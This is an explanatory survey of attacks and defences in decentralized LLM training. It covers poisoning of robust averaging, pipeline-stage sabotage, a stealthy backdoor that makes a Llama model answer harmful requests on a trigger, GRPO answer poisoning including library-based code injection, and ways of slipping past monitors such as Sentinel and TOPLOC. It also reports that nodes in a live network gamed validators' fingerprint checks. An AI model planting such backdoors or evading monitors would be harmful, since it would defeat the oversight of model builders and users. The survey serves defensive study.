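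With worker momentum, each node sends a running average of its recent gradients instead of the latest one, and the aggregator applies a robust rule to these averages. If the average covers about ten rounds, random noise shrinks by a factor of roughly √10, or 3.2, but a constant shift introduced by an attacker stays the same size. A shift as large as one round's typical noise is then about three times as large as the typical noise in the averages, so a robust rule can catch it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with momentum, and with honest nodes drawing on the same data, the remaining error shrinks towards zero as training continues.

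In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 nodes, five of them hostile (eleven for one type of attack), momentum helped nearly every averaging rule, including against Baruch and colleagues' attack. Centred clipping did best overall and came close to the accuracy of a run without attackers. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) calls momentum the leading approach in the field.

The proof assumes that the same nodes are hostile throughout. If different nodes can turn hostile in each round, the impossibility result applies to every method, with or without memory. This is a serious limitation for open networks, where participants come and go and an owner with a bad record might return under a new name. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* also describes the opposite problem, in which a recovered machine's earlier bad results can still affect the average it sends.

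### When honest nodes hold different data

Robust averaging rules can harm training even when every node is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits in which one digit made up half of the images, another a quarter, and so on. Sixteen honest nodes each processed one image at a time. With Krum or the median, the classifier learned only the two most common digits and stalled at 75% accuracy, because the rules treated updates from rarer digits as outliers. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this problem. The researchers warn that language tasks also often produce rare but important large values.

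In that experiment all the nodes drew on the same pool of images, so larger batches would have made their updates more alike. Larger batches help less if the nodes hold different kinds of data. Suppose nine nodes train on English text and one on Finnish. The Finnish node makes large changes to parameters that the others hardly touch. If the rule is strict enough to reject those changes, the model never learns Finnish, but a rule lenient enough to accept them would also accept the same changes from an attacker.

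No cleverer comparison of the updates can avoid this choice. Suppose nine nodes send 0 for some parameter and the tenth sends D. If the tenth node is honest, the right answer is D/10. If it is hostile, the right answer is 0. The rule sees the same ten numbers either way, so its answer must be wrong by at least D/20 in one of the two cases. More generally, let δ be the share of hostile nodes that a rule should tolerate and ζ the standard deviation of the honest nodes' values, which measures how much they differ. The same argument, with a share δ of the nodes sending D, gives

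squared error ≥ δ × ζ² / (4 × (1 − δ))

Karimireddy and colleagues state a limit of the same form. It is proportional to the share of hostile nodes times the squared distance between honest updates, and adding nodes doesn't lower it.

If all nodes draw on the same data, organisers can at least reduce the spread. Yin and colleagues proved that the error of any rule is at least of the order

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

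where m is the number of machines, n is now the number of training examples on each, and α is the hostile share. The second term is the ordinary error of learning from limited data, and the first is the extra error that attackers can cause. Giving each machine four times as much data halves the first term. When the nodes' data differ in kind, part of the spread remains however much data each node has.

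Organisers who assign the training text can limit this by giving every node a similar mixture. For networks with private data, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) offers a partial remedy in which the aggregator averages updates in small random groups, then applies a robust rule to the group averages, which usually differ less than individual updates. But one attacker can spoil a whole group. If three of 16 nodes are hostile and the nodes are grouped in pairs, up to three of the eight averages are bad, so the hostile share can double from 19% to 38%. *Fixing by Mixing* also argues that, in the worst case, grouping does not reduce the differences at all.

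### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google argue that most of this research assumes far too many attackers. Google's phone keyboard, which is trained by federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. The researchers consider it realistic for an attacker to control 0.01% of devices for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each phone, and 0.1% for data poisoning.

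At those shares, every robust rule tested limited the accuracy loss to about one percentage point or less on three datasets. A plain size limit worked as well as the more complicated rules. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants hostile, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five percentage points under the size limit.

Even plain averaging withstood attacks better than earlier work had suggested, but the paper gives inconsistent figures. For model poisoning on a handwriting dataset, its introduction reports that accuracy fell from 83.4% to 73.4%, while its results section reports a loss of about two points.

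Random selection explains much of this resilience. In the handwriting test, the server picked 50 of 34,000 participants per round. If 0.01% are hostile, it picks one of them in only about one round in 200. The scoring also raises the measured resilience, because the researchers recorded the best accuracy the model reached at any point in training. Under plain averaging, one hostile update can destroy the model, but the score still reflects its accuracy before that happened. This scoring is reasonable if the organisers can go back to an earlier checkpoint. The study does not cover backdoors.

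Little of this applies to a network of a few dozen large nodes. One hostile node among 16 is 6% of the total, about 600 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. Nearly every node may also contribute to every round, so selecting nodes at random offers little protection.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider networks of up to 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, in which everyone takes part in each round. They argue, without reporting tests, that model poisoning can be ruled out there because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. The only attack they report testing in this setting is data poisoning by a small share of the organisations' customers, and it had no effect. The argument about contracts fits a whitelisted run fairly well but not a permissionless network, where contributors may be anonymous.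 Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator has already dealt with fake accounts.

Their point about cost still matters. They estimate that an attacker who buys devices would pay about $25 per phone. A node in a run like Covenant-72B costs far more, but in a small network an attacker needs only a few. The experiments with 20% hostile nodes are probably more relevant to such networks than those with 0.01%.

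### Text, compression and long local training

The experiments above used image classifiers or other small models, and defences that worked there may not work on text. In *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning*, Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie trained a small network to recognise spam text messages. Of the 100 nodes, 33 were hostile. The researchers' system used Multi-Krum, set to tolerate 40 hostile nodes, and withstood most of the attacks. But when the hostile nodes swapped the labels in their data and each trained its own model, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell almost to zero, and two rival defences also failed.

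The share of hostile participants was within the range that Multi-Krum is supposed to tolerate. The researchers suspect that similarity measures can't detect swapped labels when there are only two classes, or perhaps in text generally. A two-class spam filter is very different from a large language model, so the result is mainly a reason not to rely on the theoretical limit.

Compression causes a more basic problem for rules that work one parameter at a time, because each node sends values for only a small share of the parameters. If 16 nodes each sent 64 of every 4,096 numbers, as in Covenant-72B, and chose them independently, each parameter would receive an average of 0.25 values, and nearly all the entries would be zero. The median would then be zero almost everywhere, and the model would stop learning. A trimmed mean would usually discard the few real values. The effect would be milder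 in practice because nodes send their largest changes and probably choose many of the same parameters, but these rules would still be poorly suited to compressed updates.

Krum has a different problem. It would tend to choose the update from a node that had done no work, because two honest updates that change entirely different parameters are further from each other than either is from an update full of zeros. Limiting the length of each whole update avoids both problems, because it doesn't require nodes to change the same parameters.

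Long local training both helps and hurts robust averaging. Over 30 steps, the direction that honest nodes share adds up 30-fold, while independent random noise grows only by √30, so the noise becomes about 5.5 times smaller relative to the useful part of the update. This makes malicious updates harder to disguise as honest ones, much as momentum does. But the proofs for Krum and momentum assume that honest updates estimate the gradient at a single shared starting point, and this no longer holds because the nodes' models drift apart during those steps.

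Some network designs rule out these defences. In a ring like INTELLECT-1's, no machine has all the separate updates to compare. An aggregator can compare updates in fine-tuning with adapters, but to catch the attack by Dong and colleagues, it would have to multiply each adapter's two tables together first.

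## What can a node do when it holds only some of the model's layers?

Robust averaging works when every node proposes a change to the same parameters. In pipeline parallelism, each stage has different parameters and one node's output is the next node's input, so a false value reaches the next node without being averaged with other nodes' values.

These pipelines can be long. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports that the IOTA network has begun training a 100-billion-parameter model with a 16-stage pipeline on single GPUs around the world.

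### Why averaging rules don't work between stages

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, explained why the defences from federated learning don't carry over. In a single pipeline, only one node holds each stage, so the next node has no other version of the activations to compare with those it received. Even if it received only zeros, it couldn't reliably tell that they were false.

Larger runs have several copies of each stage, but each copy processes different text. If three copies are working on a recipe, a contract and a poem, their activations differ even when all three nodes are honest. Taking the median would produce activations that match none of the three texts, but the next stage needs the activations for the specific text it is processing.

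Splitting the model by layers also creates many more messages to check. For every batch, a 16-stage pipeline passes activations forward 15 times and gradients back 15 times, and a hostile node can falsify any message it sends.

The robust averaging rules from the previous section are still useful within each stage, where nodes that hold copies of the same layers have to combine their changes. These rules do not check the activations.

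### How one bad signal spreads

False activations do more damage than false gradients. Every later stage computes with the false activations, which makes the loss and the gradients sent back to all the stages wrong, whereas a false gradient affects only the stages before the attacker's. *Sentinel* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) adds that activations are much larger than gradients, which leaves more room for a large change.

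A hostile node that holds one stage of the model can corrupt a larger share of the gradients than one that holds the whole model. In a network with 16 stages and eight copies of each, one node is less than 1% of the 128 nodes. But an eighth of the text passes through it, so it can spoil an eighth of the gradients in every stage. If each of the 128 nodes held the whole model, one node would supply 1/128 of the averaged gradient.

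An error can also grow on the way. Suppose the attacker at stage s changes the activations by an amount δ, and each later stage j enlarges a small difference in its input by at most a factor Lⱼ. After the last stage, p, the error is at most

δ × Lₛ₊₁ × Lₛ₊₂ × … × Lₚ

If every factor is 1.2, ten stages can enlarge the error about sixfold. If the factors are below 1, the error shrinks. An attacker at an early stage is usually more dangerous because more factors follow that stage.

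Growth of this kind can cause a monitor to flag an honest node instead of the attacker. Suppose the monitor flags any stage where the error exceeds 1, and the attacker introduces an error of 0.5. If each later stage multiplies the error by 1.2, it grows to 0.6, 0.72, 0.86 and then 1.04, so the monitor flags the fourth honest node after the attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis call this the cascading effect. It also happens when false gradients are passed backward through the stages.

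### Sabotage from one stage

Lu and colleagues also carried out the first attack on pipeline parallelism. They split language models across six machines for fine-tuning and had one of the middle machines either reverse the signs of its activations or replace its gradients with random noise. The attack rate is how often that machine tampered. The table gives the models' perplexity on web text, where lower is better.

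| Model | No attack | False activations, rate 0.3 | False activations, rate 0.7 | False gradients, rate 0.3 | False gradients, rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 41 | 38 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At the higher rate, the attack ruined both models. The results at the lower rate are hard to interpret because the attacked model did better than the undisturbed one in seven of 12 tests across the three datasets. The researchers suspect that the undisturbed models had trained for too long on too little text, which would make them a poor baseline.

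This attack is now mainly of historical interest as a threat. It destroys the model, so anyone watching the loss would notice, even if they didn't know which node was responsible.

Lu and colleagues proposed repeating the work as a defence. Each node also holds a copy of the previous node's layers, runs them on the same input and raises an alarm if the result differs from what it received. The accusing node may be lying, so an alarm narrows the blame only to two neighbouring stages, and even that requires a trusted central server to relay all the data. The server then skips both stages for that batch and continues training.

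The researchers argue that this check always detects tampering, but they assume that only one stage is hostile. If two neighbouring stages collude, the second can choose not to report the first's tampering. Duplicating all the work also halves the network's speed, by Dolatabadi and colleagues' estimate.

### A backdoor planted from the middle of the model

In April 2026, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues described a subtler attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor through a single stage while barely changing the validation loss, which is the loss on text kept out of training. According to Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, the attacker could change only the layers in that stage and saw neither the text going in nor the answers coming out. Gensyn develops decentralized training and employs some of the researchers.

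The target was a one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model was split into four stages of four layers each, and the attacker held the second. The network then fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. Before the run, the attacker had used his own copy of the public starting model to train the hidden behaviour into the layers of his stage. During the run, he blended that change into his stage a little at a time.

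The activations an attacker receives carry information about the words in the text, so he doesn't need to read the text itself. His altered layers can respond to traces of the trigger in those activations and steer the later layers, held by honest nodes, towards a different answer.

The researchers tested the finished model on harmful requests and had another model judge whether its answers were safe:

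- With the trigger in the request, the model answered 94% of the harmful requests.
- Without it, the share was about 20%, roughly the same as for a model fine-tuned without an attack. Ordinary fine-tuning had already weakened the safety training, so the backdoor's own effect is smaller than 94% suggests.
- After a further round of safety training, the trigger still worked on about 60% of harmful requests.

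The gradual approach mattered. When the attacker inserted the whole change at the start of the run, the later safety training erased it.

The experiment shows that the attack is possible, but not how well it would work in a large network. It used one small model, one fine-tuning dataset and one position for the attacker, although the paper's abstract says the attack works regardless of the dataset. The attacker also had to know the starting model, which is normally available to participants in an open network, and exactly which layers he would hold. Ersoy and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know his position could prepare a change for every possible stage, though this would take more work.

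The most important difference from large runs may be that only one node held each stage, so the attacker's layers went into the finished model as he left them. In a run like Pluralis-8B, averaging with honest copies of the same stage would dilute the change. The attacker's influence would depend on his share of the average, as in data parallelism, but the average would cover only the nodes in his stage, which are far fewer than in the whole network. Ersoy and colleagues did not test this and left defences to future work.

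### Watching the traffic between stages

Sentinel, a defence that Dolatabadi and colleagues presented in March 2026, places a trusted machine, called a verifier, between consecutive stages. All activations and gradients pass through these verifiers, which check whether these values look normal for that stage without repeating the work.

To define "normal", each verifier keeps a running average m of what the d nodes in a stage have sent:

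new m = β × m + (1 − β) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_d) / d

Here hᵢ is the latest signal from node i, and β determines how slowly the average changes. The researchers used 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for gradients, so the average covers roughly the last five to ten steps. The verifier leaves suspicious signals out of the average.

It then measures how far each new signal is from the running average in four ways:

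- the average absolute difference between the numbers
- the average squared difference after rescaling both lists to the same spread
- the share of numbers whose sign differs
- the difference between the two overall distributions of values, estimated along random directions.

Different attacks show up in different measures, so a node becomes a suspect if any one of them is unusual. The verifier decides what is unusual from recent honest signals. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the recent distances fall. The verifier flags a node whose distance D satisfies

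|D − q₂| ≥ k × (q₃ − q₁)

If the three values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and k is 1.5, the verifier flags distances of 0.7 or less and 1.3 or more. The lower limit can catch a node that skipped the work and sent something close to the average, because its distance would be unusually small. The verifier keeps adjusting k so that it would have flagged only a small share of recent honest signals, typically 1% or less.

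Each flag adds a point to a node's violation counter, and the fifth point leads to a ban. A signal more than 100 times over the limit leads to an immediate ban. A node loses a point after 100 clean steps in a row, which protects honest owners from a brief fault or an odd batch of text. A node that misbehaves only occasionally may never reach five points, but the verifiers also limit the damage from each flagged signal by sending the stored average of earlier gradients back through the pipeline instead of the real ones.

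To limit the cascading effect, a verifier that flags a node also alerts the verifiers further along, so they don't count later anomalies in the same batch against the nodes they check. This works only if the error is large enough to detect at its source. Otherwise, an honest node can still be flagged.

### How well Sentinel works

Most of the tests used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, split into 16 stages with eight copies of each. A few servers simulated the 128 nodes. In the tests below, a quarter of the nodes in each attacked stage were hostile.

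| Attack | Hostile nodes caught | Final loss with Sentinel | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros sent as activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Old activations sent again | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Old gradients sent again | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Signs of some gradient values reversed | 0% | 3.94–3.99 | 3.93–3.99 |

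The verifiers need the running average. When they compared each signal only with the stage's current average, resent activations pushed the loss to 6.25, and more than three quarters of the nodes they flagged were honest.

Sentinel stopped every attack that would have wrecked the model but missed some weaker ones entirely. In the last row of the table, an undetected attack left the loss at 3.99 instead of 3.82, which makes perplexity almost a fifth higher. That is considerable harm for a training run, and it casts doubt on the argument by Dolatabadi and colleagues that attacks too weak to detect do negligible harm.

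Their mathematical argument also has a gap. It proves that the verifier will miss any change below a certain size, and the researchers then treat that size as the largest change an attacker can hide. To support this, they would also need to prove that the verifier catches every larger change. A large change can leave a distance measure unaffected. For example, multiplying every number by ten doesn't change any signs, so a measure that only compares signs would miss it. Using four measures makes such misses rarer, but the proof does not rule them out.

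Sentinel was less accurate in harder tests, in which hostile nodes used a mixture of attacks:

| Test | Nodes | Hostile share per attacked stage | Hostile nodes caught | Accused nodes that were hostile | Loss (without attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 128 | 37.5% | 92% | 84% | 3.83 (3.82) |
| 0.6 billion, six times as many steps | 128 | 50%, one active at a time | 86% | 76% | 3.36 (3.35) |
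| 4 billion parameters | 176 | 37.5% | 69% | 95% | 3.71 (3.67) |
| 0.6 billion, on separate cloud machines | 128 | 37.5% | 67–75% | 100% | – |

The percentages in the first row mean that the verifiers caught 36 of 39 hostile nodes and wrongly accused seven honest ones. They did worse against some single attacks on a model with 1.2 billion parameters, for which the researchers had done little tuning. They never caught added noise, and when hostile nodes sent old activations again, five of every eight nodes the verifiers accused were honest.

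The largest model, with four billion parameters, trained for only 5,000 steps. At the batch size used, that is about 490 million tokens, a thousandth of what Pluralis-8B processed. The test shows that Sentinel can run on a model of this size, but gives little evidence of how it would perform over months of training.

The cloud test is the most realistic, and it used SWARM, a design that sends each batch to any free node in the next stage. Training went on normally with Sentinel and broke down without it. But Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that, in this design specifically, an undetected attacker exchanges data with many verifiers over time and can distort all their running averages. The verifiers might then accuse every honest node in a stage.

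### What Sentinel takes for granted

The verifiers must be honest, since each one can read and change everything that passes through it. The researchers expect the organiser to run them, so participants still have to trust the organiser. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle because verifiers don't need GPUs. In the researchers' example, a verifier costs about $0.15 per hour, compared with about $1.21 for a training node.

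The organiser must also run the model's first and last layers, as Pluralis did for Pluralis-8B. In the experiments, honest nodes always ran the first layer and the last two. A hostile node at the start could poison the text directly, and one at the end could falsify the loss. A verifier further along would then have no honest signal to compare with.

Training also has to begin with only honest nodes so that the verifiers can learn normal signals. This phase took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in most tests, and ending it much earlier made the verifiers wrongly flag honest nodes more often. An organiser could start with one copy of the model on its own machines and admit the public later. This is practical for a long run, where 1,000 steps is a small share of the training. But if an attacker had secretly taken over one of those machines, the verifiers would learn the attacker's signals as normal.

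The hardest condition to guarantee is that hostile nodes make up less than half of every stage. When more than half the nodes in a stage look unusual at once, the verifier attributes this to a change in training and clears all the flags. An attacker who controls most of a stage can use this to disable the defence there.

Assigning nodes to stages at random helps, but only if each stage has many copies. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every stage has an honest majority if the number of hostile nodes is at most

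dp/2 − p × √((d/2) × ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages and d the number of nodes in each. With 16 stages and ε set to 5%, the formula allows 528 hostile nodes out of 1,600 if each stage has 100 nodes, but only 19 out of 256 if each has 16. With eight nodes per stage, as in most of the experiments, the result is negative, so the proof guarantees nothing.

The formula is cautious, but the exact risk can still be high. If each node has a 25% chance of being hostile, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of 16 eight-node stages will have four or more hostile nodes. If each node's chance is 10%, the risk falls to about 8%. The experiments avoided this problem by placing the same number of hostile nodes in every attacked stage.

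Hostile nodes can also coordinate. In one test, Sentinel worked when up to 60% of the hostile nodes attacked at the same moment, but above that share it wrongly flagged many more honest nodes. It also caught every attacker who knew how the defence worked and tried to drift slowly from the running average. Without Sentinel, though, that attack pushed the loss to almost 7.8, so it was sabotage rather than a hidden change.

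### No published test covers a stealthy pipeline backdoor

Sentinel's developers designed it to counter disruption and say that backdoors are outside its scope. They tolerate weak attacks because these hardly affect the loss. That reasoning does not apply to backdoors, which can succeed with little effect on the loss, as Ersoy and colleagues' attack did.

Nobody appears to have tested Sentinel, or any other defence, against a backdoor planted by a pipeline node. Sentinel would probably have difficulty detecting the attack by Ersoy and colleagues, because the altered layers produce nearly normal activations on ordinary text and Sentinel's running average adapts to slow changes. In their set-up, which has one node per stage, the average would consist entirely of the attacker's own signals.

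Lu and colleagues' repeated computation might do better, depending on how the neighbour updates its copy of the layers. If the neighbour copies the attacker's parameters, it copies the backdoor too, and the results match. If it computes each update itself, the two versions drift apart and the results fail the check.

In runs with several nodes per stage, robust averaging may be the more relevant defence, because the attacker has to get altered parameters into the stage's average. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined Sentinel with robust averaging and reported a final loss of 3.87 with Krum and 3.88 with Bulyan, compared with 3.84 for an undisturbed run. But the hostile nodes in that test falsified only the signals between stages, so it shows that the defences can run together, not that they would stop a backdoor.

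The closest published tests come from related kinds of training, such as split learning, in which several participants each turn their own part of the data into activations and a trusted server uses these to train the rest of the model. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for poisoned activations against five backdoor attacks and found it effective, while robust averaging rules gave only limited protection. The filter assumes that most activations are clean and looks for those that lie far from the rest. The tests used image classifiers, and the server received the activations for many examples at once. Activations from a language model vary with the text in ways that small images may not reproduce.

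Biswas and colleagues evaluated a defence against stealthy backdoors in language models. In their 16-node network, each node tests the adapters it receives before averaging them. It shows the model an example of a refusal and checks how readily the model copies it, since a model trained to refuse on a trigger copies refusals more often. Nodes that received the same adapter then compare results and vote. With this and a second, similar test, the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%. The nodes rejected every backdoored adapter and at most 4.7% of the honest ones.

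A pipeline node can't run these tests alone, because a few layers from the middle of a model can't produce answers. The organiser could assemble all the stages and question the complete model, but these tests are designed to detect hidden refusals. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted instead makes the model answer requests it should refuse, so detecting it would require a different test.

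## What changes when nodes share generated answers instead of gradients?

In decentralized reinforcement learning, nodes send generated answers instead of gradients, so robust averaging rules have no gradients to compare. In INTELLECT-2, only trusted machines trained on the scored answers. In other networks, such as Gensyn's RL Swarm, each node trains its own model on everyone's answers.

Most of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the nodes write a group of answers, often a dozen or more. A scoring program typically gives an answer 1 point if it has the right format and the right result, and 0 otherwise. Because GRPO doesn't use human ratings, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls it essentially robust to attackers who poison such ratings. The paper notes an exception for decentralized networks, where the answers come from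 untrusted nodes. (Poisoned training problems can also plant a backdoor under automatic scoring, as *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) found, but that attack doesn't need a hostile node.)

### One score for every word

GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group. If answer i has the score rᵢ, and the group's scores have the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, the answer's advantage is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

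Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group has 12 answers, three of them from an attacker who always gets the result right:

| Correct answers among the nine honest ones | Mean score | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
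| 9 | 1 | 0 | – |

In the last row, all the scores are equal, so the group teaches the model nothing.

The software applies an answer's advantage to every token in it. If the attacker starts each of his three answers with an irrelevant phrase, training makes the phrase more likely along with the correct reasoning. In the first row, every answer with the phrase is correct and every answer without it is wrong, so training reinforces the phrase even though it didn't make the answers correct. The attacker's influence shrinks as the honest nodes improve, because more of the correct answers then lack the phrase.

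### Four attacks

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, presented the first attacks on decentralized GRPO. They trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one of them controlled by the attacker, for 100 iterations of answering and training, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The attack success rate was the share of the honest nodes' answers that contained the unwanted content.

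| Attack | What the attacker's answers contained | Effect on honest nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | The phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning | Almost 100% success within about 40 iterations |
| False equation | 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5, followed by the correct result | About 90% success |
| Code injection | A working program that loads a software library the attacker could own | Just over 50% success |
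| Overlong answers | Correct but unusually long reasoning | Answers more than twice as long |

These attacks need no secret trigger, so they are not backdoors. Anyone who read the model's answers would notice the inserted phrase. The false equation appears only when a problem calls for that sum, but it made the honest models get clearly more of those problems wrong. The success rate levelled off at 90% partly because the researchers did not count other wrong sums that the models sometimes wrote, such as 2 + 2 = 3.

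Code injection had the lowest success rate but is probably the most dangerous of the four. The attacker could keep the library harmless during training and add malicious code after the model's release. However, the honest models' scores fell noticeably during the attack, which could alert an organiser.

In an appendix, Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks on a model with three billion parameters. Success rates passed 50% after about 20 iterations, but most attacks took more iterations to work than in the smaller model. Code injection was no more effective, but the overlong answers had a much greater effect. Both models are small, and the maths problems were at primary-school level, so the speed of these attacks may not carry over to a model like INTELLECT-2.

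The success of these attacks also depends on how the network divides the work. If all nodes answer the same problems, each contributes only part of every group, and the inserted-text attack failed when the attacker's share was very low. If each node chooses its own problems and writes the whole group, the attacker's answers are compared only with one another, and the false-equation attack lost little strength at lower shares. The false-equation attack requires this second arrangement because the attacker has to pick problems in which 2 + 2 comes up. *INTELLECT-2* describes a rule that removes this choice by having the software determine each node's problems from the node's address, the training step and the number of answers the node has already submitted.

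Keeping the correct results secret from the nodes did not stop the attacks, because the attacker had the model solve each problem several times and assumed the most common result was right. A standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model also gave little protection, and it slowed honest learning.

### Checking the words and judging the answers

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. The first requires all nodes to hold the same model. Honest nodes in the experiment always chose each token from the model's 50 most likely next tokens, so a node that receives an answer can run it through its own copy of the model once and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50.

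This check takes little compute, and it stopped the inserted text and the code injection. It failed against the false equation because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief*, a blog post about the same research, reports that the check caught roughly 20% of these answers. The check probably also has to run from the start of training, because once a model has learned the inserted phrase, the phrase is one of its likely continuations and passes.

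The second defence works even if the nodes hold different models. Each node gives the answers it receives to a separate language model, the judge, which checks for errors and irrelevant or malicious content. If the judge rejects an answer, that answer's score becomes zero. The judge has to understand the task but need not be an expert in it. The judge in the main experiments had 14 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as the model being trained.

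According to the paper, the judge completely stopped the inserted text and the code injection, but the blog post reports that the researchers could not use the judge successfully on code. The false equation spread for about 50 iterations before the honest models unlearned it.

In a separate test, the researchers measured how often different judges accepted poisoned and honest maths answers:

| Judge | False equation accepted | Inserted text accepted | Good honest answers accepted |
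|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5% | 3.75% | 75% |
| 14 billion, without written reasoning | 19% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion | 7% | 38% | 83% |
| 32 billion | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that was best at catching attacks also rejected a quarter of the good answers. A larger judge is not always safer, since the largest one detected false sums well but often missed the irrelevant phrase.

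Using the model in training as its own judge didn't work. The model was rewarded for good answers but not for good verdicts, and it ended up accepting everything. A separate judge is vulnerable in a different way because it reads the attacker's text, which could include wording designed to mislead it. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to either defence.

Neither defence stopped the overlong answers. The attacker produced them by having the model answer each problem many times and submitting the longest correct answer. Every token was one the model might well have chosen, and the reasoning contained nothing false or malicious. A checker who sees one such answer can't tell whether the node selected it for its length or the model happened to write a long one.

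Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting answers to a length that suits the task. INTELLECT-2 had a similar measure, but used it to let users choose how long the model reasons. Its software subtracted 0.0003 points for every token by which an answer missed a target length. A correct answer of 4,000 tokens with a target of 2,000 would score 0.4 instead of 1, so selecting long answers would probably have been much less effective in INTELLECT-2.

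### What TOPLOC verifies

INTELLECT-2's organisers also needed to know whether nodes had used the right model, since a node could save money by running a smaller one. They used TOPLOC, a fingerprinting method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed for this purpose. It uses the activations from the model's last layer, a list of several thousand numbers for each token:

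1. While writing an answer, the node records the 128 largest numbers and their positions once every 32 tokens. It packs each set into a fingerprint of 258 bytes.
2. The node submits the fingerprints with the answer.
3. A trusted validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the stated model and compares the resulting numbers with the fingerprints.

Checking an answer can be up to 100 times faster than generating it, because the validator can process all the tokens at once, while the node must produce them one at a time. The comparison allows for small differences, since different GPUs round numbers differently. The fingerprint uses only large numbers, because rounding affects them least.

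In tests by Ong and colleagues, honest runs on different hardware and software had at most 28 clear mismatches among the 128 numbers. A hidden instruction added to the prompt caused at least 67, and a different model at least 125. With a limit of 38 mismatches, the method caught every substitution and rejected no honest answer. The researchers expect slightly fine-tuned models and very small prompt changes to be much harder to detect.

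A valid fingerprint shows that the stated model has processed the text, but not that it wrote the text. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, point out that a node could write any text, run the correct model over it and obtain perfect fingerprints. TOPLOC alone would therefore miss all four attacks by Blagoev and colleagues. It would catch an attacker who wrote poisoned answers with a tampered model and submitted that model's fingerprints, but the attacker could avoid detection by running the finished text through the correct model.

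INTELLECT-2's validators also checked that each answer either reached the maximum length or ended with a stop token to which the model gave a probability above 10%. This deterred nodes from cutting answers short to save work. The validators then checked the probabilities that the stated model assigned to the answer's tokens, because an unusual number would be near zero if a smaller model had written the answer. A node that failed a check lost its place in the network and incurred a penalty.

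These checks might catch a long inserted passage, but a five-word phrase among hundreds of tokens barely changes the overall pattern, and a false sum may change only one token. The top-50 rule is stricter because a single unlikely token is enough for rejection. INTELLECT-2 predates the attacks by about six months, so its organisers did not test their checks against them.

| Attack | Top-50 check (tested) | Judge (tested) | TOPLOC fingerprint alone (expected) |
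|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | Stopped | Stopped | Missed |
| False equation | Mostly missed | Stopped after a delay | Missed |
| Code injection | Stopped | Stopped, by the paper's account | Missed |
| Overlong answers | Missed | Missed | Missed |

### The same gap in a live network

Nodes in a real network have already exploited this gap, apparently for payment. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a reinforcement learning network on Bittensor in which anonymous nodes write answers, validators check fingerprints similar to TOPLOC's, and a central machine trains the model. Some nodes wrote their answers with a smaller model and used the correct model only to produce the fingerprints. Others changed the first few words of an answer to reveal the result, so the model no longer needed to work the problem out and its answers became much shorter.

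Templar Research responded with a check on token probabilities. It examines the least likely tenth of the tokens in the whole answer and, separately, in the opening, where a few altered words make up a larger share of the text. This should help detect a phrase inserted at the start of the reasoning, but a false sum in the middle would probably still pass. The check sometimes flags honest answers, so a node is banned only if a significant share of its sampled answers fail.

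The central machine trains on each batch of answers while the validators are still checking it. Templar Research says that a bad batch can therefore influence one window of about six minutes, and that this did not destabilise training. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a later version of the network, with seven-billion-parameter models, in which a window can include up to eight training steps. The attacks by Blagoev and colleagues needed longer than that, but stable training does not rule out a small change in the model's behaviour.

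### Removing the node's freedom to choose

A stronger check would also control the randomness. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, using random numbers that depend on a starting value called the seed. If the network assigns the seed and every node holds the same model, each problem has essentially one valid answer. A validator could reject the inserted phrase, the false equation and the unwanted library because the model would not have generated them with that seed.

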